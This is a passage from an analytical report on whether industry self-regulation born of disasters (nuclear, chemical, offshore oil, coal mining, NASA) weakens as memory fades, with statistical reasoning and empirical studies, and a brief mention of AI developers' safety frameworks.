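# Fading memory of disaster and the durability of industry self-regulation

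## What is self-regulation born of a disaster, and how could one tell that it is weakening?

Industry self-regulation consists of rules that the firms in an industry set and enforce on themselves, either individually or through a shared body. Several well-known examples began with a disaster. American electric utilities created an inspection body for their nuclear plants after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Chemical companies adopted a shared safety code after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The oil industry set up its own safety centre after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Each disaster was a founding accident, meaning one that happened at a single company but threatened the business of all the others and led them to police themselves.

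Memories of a disaster fade, though, and the people who lived through it retire. Even James Ellis, a former head of the nuclear inspection body, described self-regulation as insufficient by itself and in need of constant vigilance in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). Whether that vigilance declines, how fast, and what sustains it are old questions that now also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), where the developers of the most advanced systems have written safety rules for themselves without a disaster to prompt them.

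### What counts as self-regulation

The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 consumer protection schemes, covers any group of firms that agrees to follow common rules, whether the firms write and enforce those rules alone or share the work with government. Under government regulation, a public authority writes the rules, the law requires firms to obey them, and the authority can punish firms that do not. Many schemes fall between the two.

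Voluntary rules can also become government requirements. Before 2010, American offshore operators could choose whether to adopt their trade association's standard for managing safety, and they had not fully embraced it. After Deepwater Horizon, the government made it compulsory, as the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) recounts. An observer who watched only the industry's voluntary commitments would have missed the change or mistaken it for a retreat by the industry.

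Every operator of a dangerous plant trains its staff and maintains its equipment, for its own reasons and on its own schedule. This internal safety work becomes self-regulation when the firm binds itself to a stated rule that its competitors, a common body or the public can hold it to. Firms accept the constraint largely because they share a reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls from around 1990 in which most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have acted as regulators only in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

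This report refers repeatedly to four arrangements. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in 1979, evaluates nuclear plants and accredits their training programmes. The utilities all belong to INPO and fund it through dues. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US government's nuclear safety regulator.

After Deepwater Horizon, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, created the industry's counterpart, the Center for Offshore Safety. The center publishes guidance and pools safety data from its members, but companies may drill without joining.

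The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contains more than 100 management practices, and in its early years each company assessed its own progress in adopting them.

AI safety frameworks differ from the other cases. A framework is an AI developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written their own, and each can amend its own.

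### The claim that self-regulation fades

Fading is the weakening of safety effort, rules or enforcement as time passes after an accident. The testable claim is that an industry's self-regulation weakens the longer it goes without a serious accident, even though the hazard has not shrunk, and that the lack of serious accidents is one of the causes.

To claim that self-regulation has weakened because memory of a disaster faded, one needs evidence of both the weakening and its cause. Showing that it weakened requires a starting point, because self-regulation can be weak from the beginning. King and Lenox quote a board member of the chemical association who described its approach to laggards as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". If the association's Responsible Care program was ineffective in its first years, fading memory could not be the reason. Safety spending may also drop because the oil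 price has collapsed or a new government dislikes regulation, and either can happen 15 years after a disaster by coincidence. If fading memory is the cause, a new accident should restore the effort, and industries with frequent reminders should lose it more slowly.

Self-regulation could also grow stronger with age, as inspectors gain experience and outsiders come to depend on their work. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums, and financial analysts use them to judge utility stocks. Both groups have a reason to want honest ratings whether or not they remember 1979.

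### Five things that can weaken

An arrangement has several parts, and they need not decay together. It helps to separate attention, know-how, money and staff, written rules, and enforcement.

Attention is the time and concern that executives, engineers and outsiders give to the hazard. According to the American Academy, utility executives before Three Mile Island concentrated on how much power a plant produced and left the difficult daily running of it to others. Attention might be slipping back if chief executives stopped coming to inspection debriefings or company boards dropped safety items from their agendas. A fall in reports of near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, might be another sign, but reports also fall when fewer things go wrong.

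An industry can lose know-how while everyone in it still cares about safety. Know-how includes the skill to run a plant safely and the knowledge of why a precaution exists, and much of it is held by particular people. The best evidence of its loss is a failure whose cause somebody had already worked out. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island, learned that the critical valve failure there had occurred eleven other times and that the industry had not shared the experience. Because this happened before the accident that led to self-regulation, it shows ignorance rather than forgetting. The same pattern decades after such an accident would be good evidence of forgetting, as would poor examination results or the departure of the staff who wrote the original procedures.

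Changes in money and staff are easier to track. The NRC, for example, publishes the inspection hours it has completed against those it planned, and its staff numbers against its budget. These figures mean little unless they are compared with the workload, since a flat budget leaves half as much money per plant if the number of plants doubles.

Written rules are the easiest part to check, because anyone can compare two versions, but they are also the part most loosely tied to practice. Responsible Care required companies to keep reducing waste but specified no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies' efforts could collapse under such a code while its text stayed the same.

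Enforcement is what happens to a firm that breaks the rules, and the evidence for it is lowered grades, expulsions and referrals to government. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. When they wrote, the chemical association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its code. A long run without penalties could mean that everyone complies or that nobody is looking, and only an independent check on compliance can show which.

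Attention would probably fade first, since it can lapse without a decision or a record, and written rules would probably weaken last, since somebody has to propose and approve a change. That order may not hold for a company that wrote its rules alone and can rewrite them alone.

### Why counting accidents does not settle it

The obvious test is to see whether accidents become more frequent. Where disasters are rare this hardly works, and a small calculation shows why.

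The NRC (2026) counts 95 operating commercial reactors in the United States, including one, Palisades in Michigan, that has yet to restart. Suppose, for illustration, that serious accidents occur once in every 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year). Over ten years, 95 reactors accumulate 950 reactor-years, so the expected number of accidents is 0.95. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the probability of having none is e^(−0.95), or about 39%. If safety decays until the risk has doubled, the expected number over ten years rises to 1.9, and the probability of having none falls to e^(−1.9), or about 15%.

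So an industry that had become twice as dangerous would still have roughly a one in seven chance of going a decade without a disaster. Someone who initially gave even odds to "unchanged" and "twice as dangerous" should, after ten quiet years, assign a probability of about 72% to "unchanged". A quiet decade is therefore only weak evidence that the danger has not doubled. It would take nearly 16 years for the more dangerous industry's chance of a clean record to fall below 5%.

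The assumed rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years is also generous. At one per 10,000, the probability of a decade without an accident is 91%, and doubling the risk lowers it only to 83%. Nor would an accident prove that self-regulation had weakened. At the original rate, with no decay, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is 61%, and the chance of two or more is about 25%.

### What researchers count instead

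Researchers therefore look for events that are common enough to count. King and Lenox judged accidents too rare to reveal much about a chemical firm's performance, so they used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Emissions are a reasonable measure of how carefully a company manages its plants from day to day, but a poor measure of whether it is ready for another disaster like Bhopal.

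Nuclear engineers have a more direct measure of the danger. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up a programme in the summer of 1979 to study precursors, which are events or faults that raise the calculated chance of damage to a reactor's core above a set threshold. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. When a piece of safety equipment has been out of order, analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose over that period, and the fault is a precursor if the increase was one in a million or more. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. The threshold is then one in a million or a figure specific to the plant, whichever is higher.

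Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists 74 accident precursors for 2015 to 2024. Chance alone would typically move a count of that size by about nine in either direction, whereas doubling the underlying rate would raise it to around 148. Ten years of precursors can therefore reveal a deterioration that would probably not show in ten years of accident records.

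Precursor counts also have weaknesses. A count gives every event equal weight, yet two of Hunter's 74 account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. The analysts also start from reports that the plants file, so if plants became less candid, safety would appear to improve. In 2002, a maintenance team at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten through the reactor's lid as far as its thin steel liner. Prosecutors later charged two employees and a former contractor with hiding evidence from the regulator.

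Minor accidents, inspection results and rule changes can also help show whether self-regulation is weakening, though each has a flaw. Minor accidents provide plenty of data, but a company can reduce falls and finger cuts while neglecting the pressure in its wells. Inspection grades depend on how hard the inspectors look. The NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, but a more lenient regulator could have given the same grades to worse plants. Rule changes are public and dated, so they are the easiest to match against the time since an accident, although practice may have shifted years earlier. Because these measures fail in different ways, evidence of decline from several is far more convincing than evidence from one.

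### Complacency and justified relaxation

An industry may have done nothing wrong even if all the measures show that it inspects less and requires less than it did after the accident that led it to regulate itself. Complacency means relaxing precautions because nothing has gone wrong, when the danger has not fallen to match. Industries and governments write many rules in the months after a disaster, under pressure and with incomplete knowledge, and some of those rules turn out to duplicate others or to prevent very little harm. Dropping them frees people to work on more serious hazards.

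A charge of complacency therefore needs a benchmark for how much attention is appropriate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies one for people monitoring several tasks in a flight simulator, where one task is automated. The model gives the best pattern of checking, and the researchers judged participants by how much they lost by departing from it, so infrequent checking was not a fault in itself. *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011) does the same in economics by comparing the attention people give to unlikely events with the amount that would be efficient for society. Its model predicts that people will be unprepared for improbable events and identifies the conditions under which more thought about them would leave everyone better off. Outside those conditions, some neglect of remote dangers is sensible.

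No one can precisely calculate the ideal amount of inspection for a nuclear fleet or an oilfield, but one can examine the reason for relaxing each rule. A redesigned part, a better test, or a study showing that a rule never caught a problem is evidence about the hazard. An absence of accidents is weak evidence, because a decade without accidents was fairly likely in any case, and the rule may have helped to prevent them.

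A 2018 revision of US offshore rules included changes of both sorts. The government reduced some visual inspections of safety equipment because testing technology had improved, which is the right kind of reason if the new tests catch the same faults. The National Academies report that it also dropped the requirement for an outside party to verify equipment used in the most extreme conditions. Such conditions are rare, so years of trouble-free production could not show that the verification was unnecessary, and removing it had to be justified on engineering grounds.

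## Why would safety effort fade when nothing goes wrong?

Precautions can lapse without an engineering reason, and this might happen in at least five ways. People who remember the accident leave. Those who stay take each quiet year as a sign that the danger is small. Production competes with safety for money and time, and tends to get them. Staff come to see near misses and familiar faults as proof that the system is robust. The public stops watching, and the threat of government action that kept competing firms cooperating weakens. All five could operate at once, but they would make safety effort fade at different speeds, and evidence could refute any of them.

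### The people who remember leave

Peter Madsen's 2009 paper, *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, found that safety gains in American coal mines after a fatal accident wore off within about five years. His data could not show why, but he suggested to his university, BYU, that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year and take their memory of the accident with them.

If 37% of a mine's workers leave each year and everyone is equally likely to go, the share of witnesses still there after n years is 0.63 to the power n, or about 40% after two years and 10% after five. Turnover in real workforces is less even. If half the jobs turn over at 70% a year and the other half at 4%, the average is still 37%, but about 51% of the witnesses remain after two years and 41% after five. A mine with a stable core of experienced staff could therefore keep people who remember the disaster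 for much longer than the average turnover implies. At a workplace that loses only 5% of its people a year, about half the witnesses would still be there after 13 years.

Some departures also matter more than others, and replacing one chief executive might cause more forgetting than losing a hundred miners. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, whose research on drug companies appears in UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, list new executive leadership, reorganisation and staff turnover as causes of forgetting.

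Researchers could test whether safety effort fades because witnesses leave by comparing sites that had similar accidents but different staff turnover. If effort fades just as quickly where people stay, departures are not the main cause. Researchers could also follow the witnesses who remain. If they become as lax as their newly hired colleagues, something other than lost memory has changed their behaviour.

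### Quiet years count as evidence

An operator with a perfect memory could still relax its safety effort by learning from experience. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for such learning, shifts belief towards the possibilities that best predicted what happened.

Let λ be the unknown number of serious accidents per reactor-year. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about such a rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a second parameter b, and whose average is a/b. With a = 1 and b = 500, the starting estimate is one accident per 500 reactor-years. The probability of seeing no accidents in T reactor-years is e^(−λT), and combining this with the starting distribution gives a new gamma distribution with the same shape and with b + T in place of b. After 2,000 quiet reactor-years, which 95 reactors would accumulate in about 21 years, the estimate becomes

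1 / (500 + 2,000) = 1 / 2,500.

The calculated danger has fallen by four-fifths without anyone making a mistake. How far the estimate should fall depends on how firm it was. With a = 10 and b = 5,000, the starting estimate is also one in 500, but it rests on much stronger prior knowledge, so the same quiet period lowers it only to one in 700.

The operator makes a mistake by using the new figure to decide whether the precautions are still necessary, because that figure comes from reactors that had them. If h is the accident rate without the precautions and r is the fraction of accidents they fail to prevent, the record measures only h multiplied by r. An estimate of one in 2,500 fits a small hazard with useless precautions (h = 1/2,500, r = 1) and, equally well, a hazard five times larger with precautions that stop four accidents in five (h = 1/500, r = 1/5). Dropping the precautions would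 leave the accident rate unchanged in the first case, but in the second it would take a fleet of 95 reactors from one expected accident in 26 years to one in about five. More years without an accident cannot show which case is true, because both predict the same record. Only engineering analysis, or experience from plants that ran without the precautions, can distinguish them.

The psychologist James Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, uses the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Safety takes constant effort, but when it succeeds nothing happens, so people overlook the effort. A long quiet period can also hide the loss of a precaution. Reason describes the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, when Britain was not at war with any major power and a gleaming ship was the main route to promotion. Crews took armoured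 watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight.

If people relax because they have operated without accidents, their caution should decline with operating time, not calendar time. A reactor that stands idle for three years provides no new evidence about how safely it operates, although its staff still leave and forget. Managers' estimates of the danger should also fall. If inspections decline while those estimates stay the same, a change in managers' beliefs about the danger does not explain the decline.

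### Production wins the contest for resources

Managers may spend less on safety even if they still believe in the danger. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argued that production and safety are compatible in the long run but compete for money, people and time in the short run. Spending on production has fairly predictable results, while the results of spending on safety are harder to predict because chance plays such a large part in whether an accident happens. Production also gives managers quick and clear feedback. News about safety is intermittent and often misleading, and may become compelling only after a major accident or a string of incidents, and then only for a while.

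These choices can weaken safety years before anyone makes a visible mistake. Reason cites an INPO analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. He estimated that operators initiated only about 8% of them. Most originated in maintenance work or in decisions by managers. He called such weaknesses latent failures because they lie dormant until a local fault or error exposes them.

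Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described the same contest as movement within a space that has three limits. Beyond them, the company goes broke, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work stops being safe. Managers push away from the financial limit and workers push away from the workload limit. As people continually vary how they do their jobs, these two pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safety. One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, timetables and vessel design had each made choices that suited their own department, and none could easily see how those choices combined.

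Layers of protection hide the effects of declining safety effort. If a fault must pass three independent barriers to cause an accident, and each barrier fails once in 100 times, one fault in a million causes an accident. If staff disable one barrier to save time, one in 10,000 does. A plant with 1,000 faults a year would then go from one expected accident in 1,000 years to one in ten, yet it would still have a 37% chance of a decade without an accident. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates, because breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect.

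On this account, safety effort can fade without anyone forgetting the disaster. Commercial pressure is always present, and safety campaigns counteract it only while they last. Safety effort should therefore vary more with commercial pressure than with the time since an accident. If companies with guaranteed incomes reduced their safety effort as quickly as companies in fierce competition, that would count against the explanation. The test needs care because companies can also face pressure when business is good. A high oil price gives a driller more money for maintenance but also makes each day of lost production more expensive, so researchers would have to say in advance which effect they expect to be larger.

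### Near misses and tolerated faults look like proof of safety

An uneventful year is weak evidence of safety. People often treat a near miss as a success, even though it is evidence of danger, since only luck prevented the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings for a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings for a failure. In further experiments, people with information about near misses chose riskier options than people without it.

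Participants with near-miss information felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, which bears on the Bayesian explanation. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other. An organisation could therefore keep an accurate risk calculation on file while its managers became steadily more relaxed.

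How people interpret a near miss affects how much danger they see. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) examined why people are underprepared even for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. In a summary quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, they say that people underestimate danger because of near misses they interpret as disasters that did not occur. Someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost occurred has good reason to think the danger is greater.

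NASA lost two space shuttles after flying for years with faults it knew about. Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had eroded on earlier flights. Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003 because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and foam had been coming loose for years. The original design did not allow for either problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers decided after the first incident of each kind that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, then treated later incidents as evidence that it was performing as predicted. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this the normalization of deviance.

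Warnings closer to the accidents met the same response. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three exceptionally cold nights, engineers found that hot gas had passed the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. They realised they needed data on cold temperatures, but gave collecting it low priority, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to recur. A year later, Challenger launched in cold weather. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. NASA gave the event a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same place, and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

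Each safe return strengthened the belief that the faults were harmless, although the flight record was too short to support it. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger was lost. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 38%.

NASA still halted launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and other problems that clearly threatened the vehicle. It was not cautious enough when the fault was familiar and the evidence ambiguous. This pattern fits a misreading of near misses better than general forgetting. Vaughan also doubts that forgetting explains the whole decline. Funding and safety staff rose after Challenger, but budget cuts then reversed both, and the run of successful missions helped justify the cuts. She considers it impossible to know how much ordinary forgetting contributed.

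The shuttle evidence has limits. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits Vaughan with writing most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so her agreement with the board is not independent confirmation. Investigators also chose these faults because they ended in disaster, and they give no count of the faults that NASA tolerated without harm. Finally, NASA is a government agency, so its history shows how an organisation can misjudge a hazard, but not how competing companies stop policing one another.

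Near misses could also remind people of the danger, in which case industries that have many of them should stay careful for longer. The reminder and reassurance views predict opposite behaviour after a near miss. If plants that have had near misses then tighten their precautions more than similar plants that have not, the reassurance effect is either absent in practice or too weak to matter.

### Public attention falls, and the threat of government action with it

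Everything described so far could happen inside a single company with no competitors. Self-regulation also depends on companies continuing to hold one another to shared rules, which they do partly because they fear the government will otherwise step in.

Suppose a company's precautions cost $10 million a year, and new government rules would cost it $200 million. Fear of regulation justifies the spending only if the company's own laxity would raise that year's chance of new rules by more than five percentage points. It might do so while reporters and legislators are watching the industry. Once they have moved on, the same laxity might raise the chance by only one point, and the $10 million would prevent an expected loss of $2 million. Every other company faces a similar calculation, so many could lose interest at about the same time. Those that stayed careful would be spending money to protect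 a shared reputation that the others could still damage.

Rasmussen lists public awareness and the political climate among the outside forces that affect how risk is managed, and UT Austin News reports that the media, lobbying groups and government agencies push companies towards accountability, particularly after a catastrophe. Neither source measures what happens as these pressures subside, so the explanation that safety effort fades with them rests more on reasoning about incentives than on observation.

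Outside checks can also weaken for reasons unrelated to memory. In Rasmussen's analysis of tanker and ferry accidents, the depressed shipping market of the 1980s left insurers and national authorities competing for shipowners' business, so they could not act as effective checks. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, which set standards for ships and certify them. An observer could easily mistake this weaker oversight for fading public concern.

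The best test would be a change in the political threat when no accident has occurred. If legislators take up a strict bill at such a time, effort should rise across the industry, and it should fall again if they abandon the bill. If companies do not respond to either event, fear of government does not sustain their effort. Where a law keeps the threat constant, this cause of fading should disappear, regardless of news coverage.

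### Lessons that outlast the people who learned them

The argument against fading is that some of an organisation's protections do not depend on people's memory. A containment wall, for example, works even if no one remembers why it was built. Reason distinguishes such "hard" defences, which include physical barriers and automatic shutdown systems, from "soft" ones, such as rules, training and the vigilance of operators.

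Habits can also survive a change of staff. Reason thinks it is easier to change an organisation's practices than its members' beliefs, and that people who act safely under good controls may come to believe in it. If so, training could make recruits cautious even if they never saw the accident. Vaughan describes how newcomers at NASA accepted established practices, even when they objected at first. In her account they inherited a tolerance of faults, but recruits to a careful organisation could inherit caution in the same way.

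Some evidence suggests that lessons from failure last unusually long. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, cite research by Madsen and Desai on orbital launches, which found that knowledge gained from failures decayed, but more slowly than knowledge gained from successes.

NASA's reforms after Challenger had mixed results. The agency included engineers throughout its prelaunch reviews and built systems to track faults over time. Improvements that depended on staff and budgets deteriorated. Trend analysis got worse when safety personnel left and contractors took over their duties. NASA also never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the Challenger investigation had recommended, which was a failure to learn rather than forgetting. But the booster joint that destroyed Challenger did not destroy another shuttle.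 Vaughan adds that hindsight tends to obscure the mistakes that the reforms prevented.

Lessons built into equipment and procedures also have weaknesses. Rasmussen observed that workers practically never follow written instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can stage a strike by doing exactly what the rules require. People also adapt to safer equipment, such as better car brakes, and may use up the extra safety margin it gives them. Reason points out that layered defences keep operators at a distance from the hazard, which makes it easier for them to stop being afraid of it. The equipment may keep working while people pay less attention to everything it does not cover.

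A procedure can also stay in place after people forget its purpose, and then nobody can defend it when someone proposes to cut it. Sometimes it should be cut. According to *Managing Organizational Forgetting* in MIT Sloan Management Review, companies need to discard some old knowledge to change, so a rule's survival is not in itself a good sign.

### The shape and speed of fading

Liu and Triantis built a simulation in which attention and knowledge decline separately. Attention jumps after a serious error, then declines at a rate proportional to how much is left, so it falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Knowledge follows attention with a delay. The simulation uses no new data, but it predicts that an organisation will stop concentrating on a hazard before it loses the ability to deal with it. It also suggests that success has a drawback, since firms that emphasised safety had fewer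 errors and therefore learned less from failure.

Some of the explanations imply that safety effort would not decline smoothly. Production pressure would make effort fall faster in years with tight budgets or deadlines. Tolerated faults would lower standards in steps, as each harmless incident made a slightly worse one acceptable. A loss of political interest would reduce effort across a whole industry at once, and a new threat of legislation could reverse the decline.

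Explanations based on departing staff, Bayesian updating and lessons becoming built in each imply a curve for safety effort over time. The table shows how much of the extra effort that followed an accident would remain under four sets of assumptions. In all but the last row, that effort falls in proportion to either the share of witnesses still employed or the estimated accident rate. In the last row, half of it is permanent and the rest falls as witnesses leave.

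| Assumption | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% of staff leave each year | 40% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% of staff leave each year | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Updating by 95 reactors, from one accident per 500 reactor-years | 72% | 51% | 34% | 21% |
| Half built in, half lost at 37% a year | 70% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis* expressed no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. An early drop in effort would also be consistent with the opposing view, which allows for a burst of vigilance that subsides to a lasting higher standard. The last two rows of the table differ by only a few percentage points for the first five years. By the twentieth year, an industry that had built in half its effort would still have that half,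 while one that relied on its accident record would be down to about a fifth and still falling. The second decade after an accident therefore helps distinguish the two views much more than the first few years do.

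## How quickly does the effect of an accident wear off?

Most of the statistical evidence comes from the first few years after an accident, when the explanations for fading are hardest to tell apart. The estimates range from one year for the lessons of a minor mining accident to more than a decade for some lessons of a failed rocket launch. Several estimates have statistical problems, and one common method produces apparent learning and forgetting even from random numbers.

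### Coal mines after a death

Madsen asked whether a fatal accident at a mine makes further fatal accidents less likely, both there and at other mines. His data came from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration and covered 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 coal mines between 1983 and 2006. According to BYU, this was the first quantitative study of whether organisations learn from disasters, which researchers had usually studied through single cases.

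A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then weakened and was gone after about five years. Madsen had expected people "to remember a little bit longer".

The average mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction would lengthen the interval to nearly 1,700 years. The figure is imprecise because these accidents are so rare. If the mines in the study were of average risk, they would be expected to have only seven or eight repeat accidents in total in the two years after the 938 deaths, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had a death are probably larger and more dangerous than average, which would make the real numbers higher, but the estimate may still rest on dozens of accidents rather than hundreds.

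The timing does not fit the simplest version of the staff turnover explanation. If caution had declined at the same rate as miners left, 37% a year, it would have averaged only about 65% of its starting strength over the first two years. For caution to cut accidents by an average of 85% over that period, it would have had to cut them by 130% at the start, which is impossible. Either the people whose caution mattered most stayed longer than the typical miner, or something other than turnover determined how quickly caution declined.

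Minor accidents had a much smaller effect. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal accident at the same mine by 7% in the following year, and then the effect disappeared.

A death at one mine also lowered the chance of a fatal accident at any other American mine by about 2.5% to 3%. This effect grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulators had tightened the rules in the meantime, and only then tapered off. The delay makes sense if rules take years to write and enforce.

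The 2.5% reduction in risk at other mines matters more than the 85% reduction at the mine that had the accident, because it applies to thousands of mines. The country had about 39 fatal coal mine accidents a year in this period, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent roughly one a year. At the mine that had the accident, an 85% reduction in a 1 in 250 annual risk would prevent about 0.003 accidents a year. If Madsen's estimates are right, nearly all the lives saved by the response to a fatal accident were at other mines. Self-regulation depends on this kind of response to accidents elsewhere.

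The evidence for a nationwide effect is mixed, however. *Fatalities and Disasters in Coal Mining* (2014) reports fewer lesser accidents and lower coal production in a state that had suffered a mining disaster, but no significant effect on mines across the country. The two findings may be compatible, because most datasets would be too noisy to show a change of 2.5%.

### What neighbouring mines did after a disaster

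*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) looks more closely at how other mines react to a disaster, defined as an accident that kills at least five people. It uses quarterly records of American underground coal mines from 2000 to 2014, a period with five disasters. The worst was the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which killed 29. The study leaves out the five mines where the disasters happened and compares other mines in the same state with mines elsewhere. It also adjusts for each mine's usual performance and for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter.

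At neighbouring mines, lesser accidents (those that caused neither death nor permanent disability) fell significantly only from the third quarter after a disaster, and output per worker fell only from the fifth. In the second year, according to the paper's 2018 revision, lesser accidents were down by 18%, deaths by 80% and coal output per hour worked by 11%. The affected states also had about 280 more coal mining managers than usual, which suggests that companies had increased supervision. Federal inspectors did not visit the neighbouring mines more often, so heavier enforcement does not explain the improvement.

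The 80% fall in deaths is much weaker evidence of a disaster's effect than it looks. Deaths at the neighbouring mines were already significantly below normal in three of the eight quarters before a disaster, which the disaster cannot have caused. In an earlier version of the paper, Gowrisankaran and colleagues grouped the quarters into years. Deaths per million hours worked were 0.32 and 0.24 below normal in the two years before a disaster, and 0.16 and 0.25 below normal in the two years after, which gives no sign that the disaster made a difference. The evidence of an effect on lesser accidents is more convincing. These averaged 45 per million hours, and were about 4 and 2 below normal in the two years before a disaster and about 9 and 8 below normal in the two years after.

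Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no significant effect on any type of accident beyond two years, but this does not show that the effect had gone. When they included the later period, the estimated reduction in lesser accidents was 8.7 per million hours in the first year, 6.5 in the second and 5.2 after that. The margin of error on the last figure runs from about 12 fewer accidents to 2 more, so although the estimates shrink over time, the improvement could have vanished or kept its full strength.

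More than two years after a disaster, output per hour was still 0.37 tons below normal, against an average of 3.1 tons, though this result is only borderline statistically significant. Extra caution may have continued to reduce output after its benefits had faded, which would mean that managers had not simply returned to their old ways.

Relaxing some precautions might even have been reasonable. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that lost output in the second year cost $4.84 per hour worked, while the avoided deaths and injuries were worth $1.93, with each life valued at $6.5 million. So a mine that dropped its extra precautions was not necessarily complacent. But the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing another disaster, because the mines that had one are not in the data. It also relies on the doubtful fall in deaths, without which the benefit would be even smaller relative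 to the cost.

A single death had a much weaker effect than a disaster. Lesser accidents at the same mine fell by 14% in the second year, with no significant change in deaths or output. The data are too thin to confirm the apparent contradiction with Madsen's 85% fall. The estimate for deaths in the second year was 0.09 per million hours below normal, with a margin of error from 0.31 below to 0.13 above. An 85% fall from the average of 0.3 would be a drop of 0.26, which is inside that range. The average mine in the sample needed more than five years to accumulate a million hours of work.

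Inspectors reacted to a single death more visibly than mines did. In the first year after a death, they spent about 170 more hours per quarter than usual at the mine (the average was 279). In the second year, the extra time fell to 67 hours, and fines and violations were no longer significantly higher than normal. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that the mines had improved in response. But inspectors were already spending about 100 extra hours per quarter at these mines in the year before the death, so the extra time was not purely a reaction to it.

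### Drug companies and rocket launches

Outside mining, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied every company that introduced a government-approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, such as a drug withdrawn for safety reasons or a prominent warning added to its label. UT Austin News reports that these companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials. The researchers treated patents as a sign of attention to innovation, and testing and articles as a sign of attention to safety.

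The shift towards safety weakened with time as companies turned back to other goals. This led to further errors, which started the cycle again. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company doing equally well on safety and innovation at once. Mines near a disaster also had lower output, so in both industries extra safety effort seems to have meant doing less well on something else.

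A decline in testing may not mean that a company has forgotten, however. It may run extra trials because a drug has caused harm, and stop when the trials have answered the question. The study also covers only eight years, so the researchers had just two years of data after an error in 2002. And they measured how companies directed their efforts, which may not reflect how safe their drugs were.

The effect faded most slowly in rocket launches. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covers more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. After one year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

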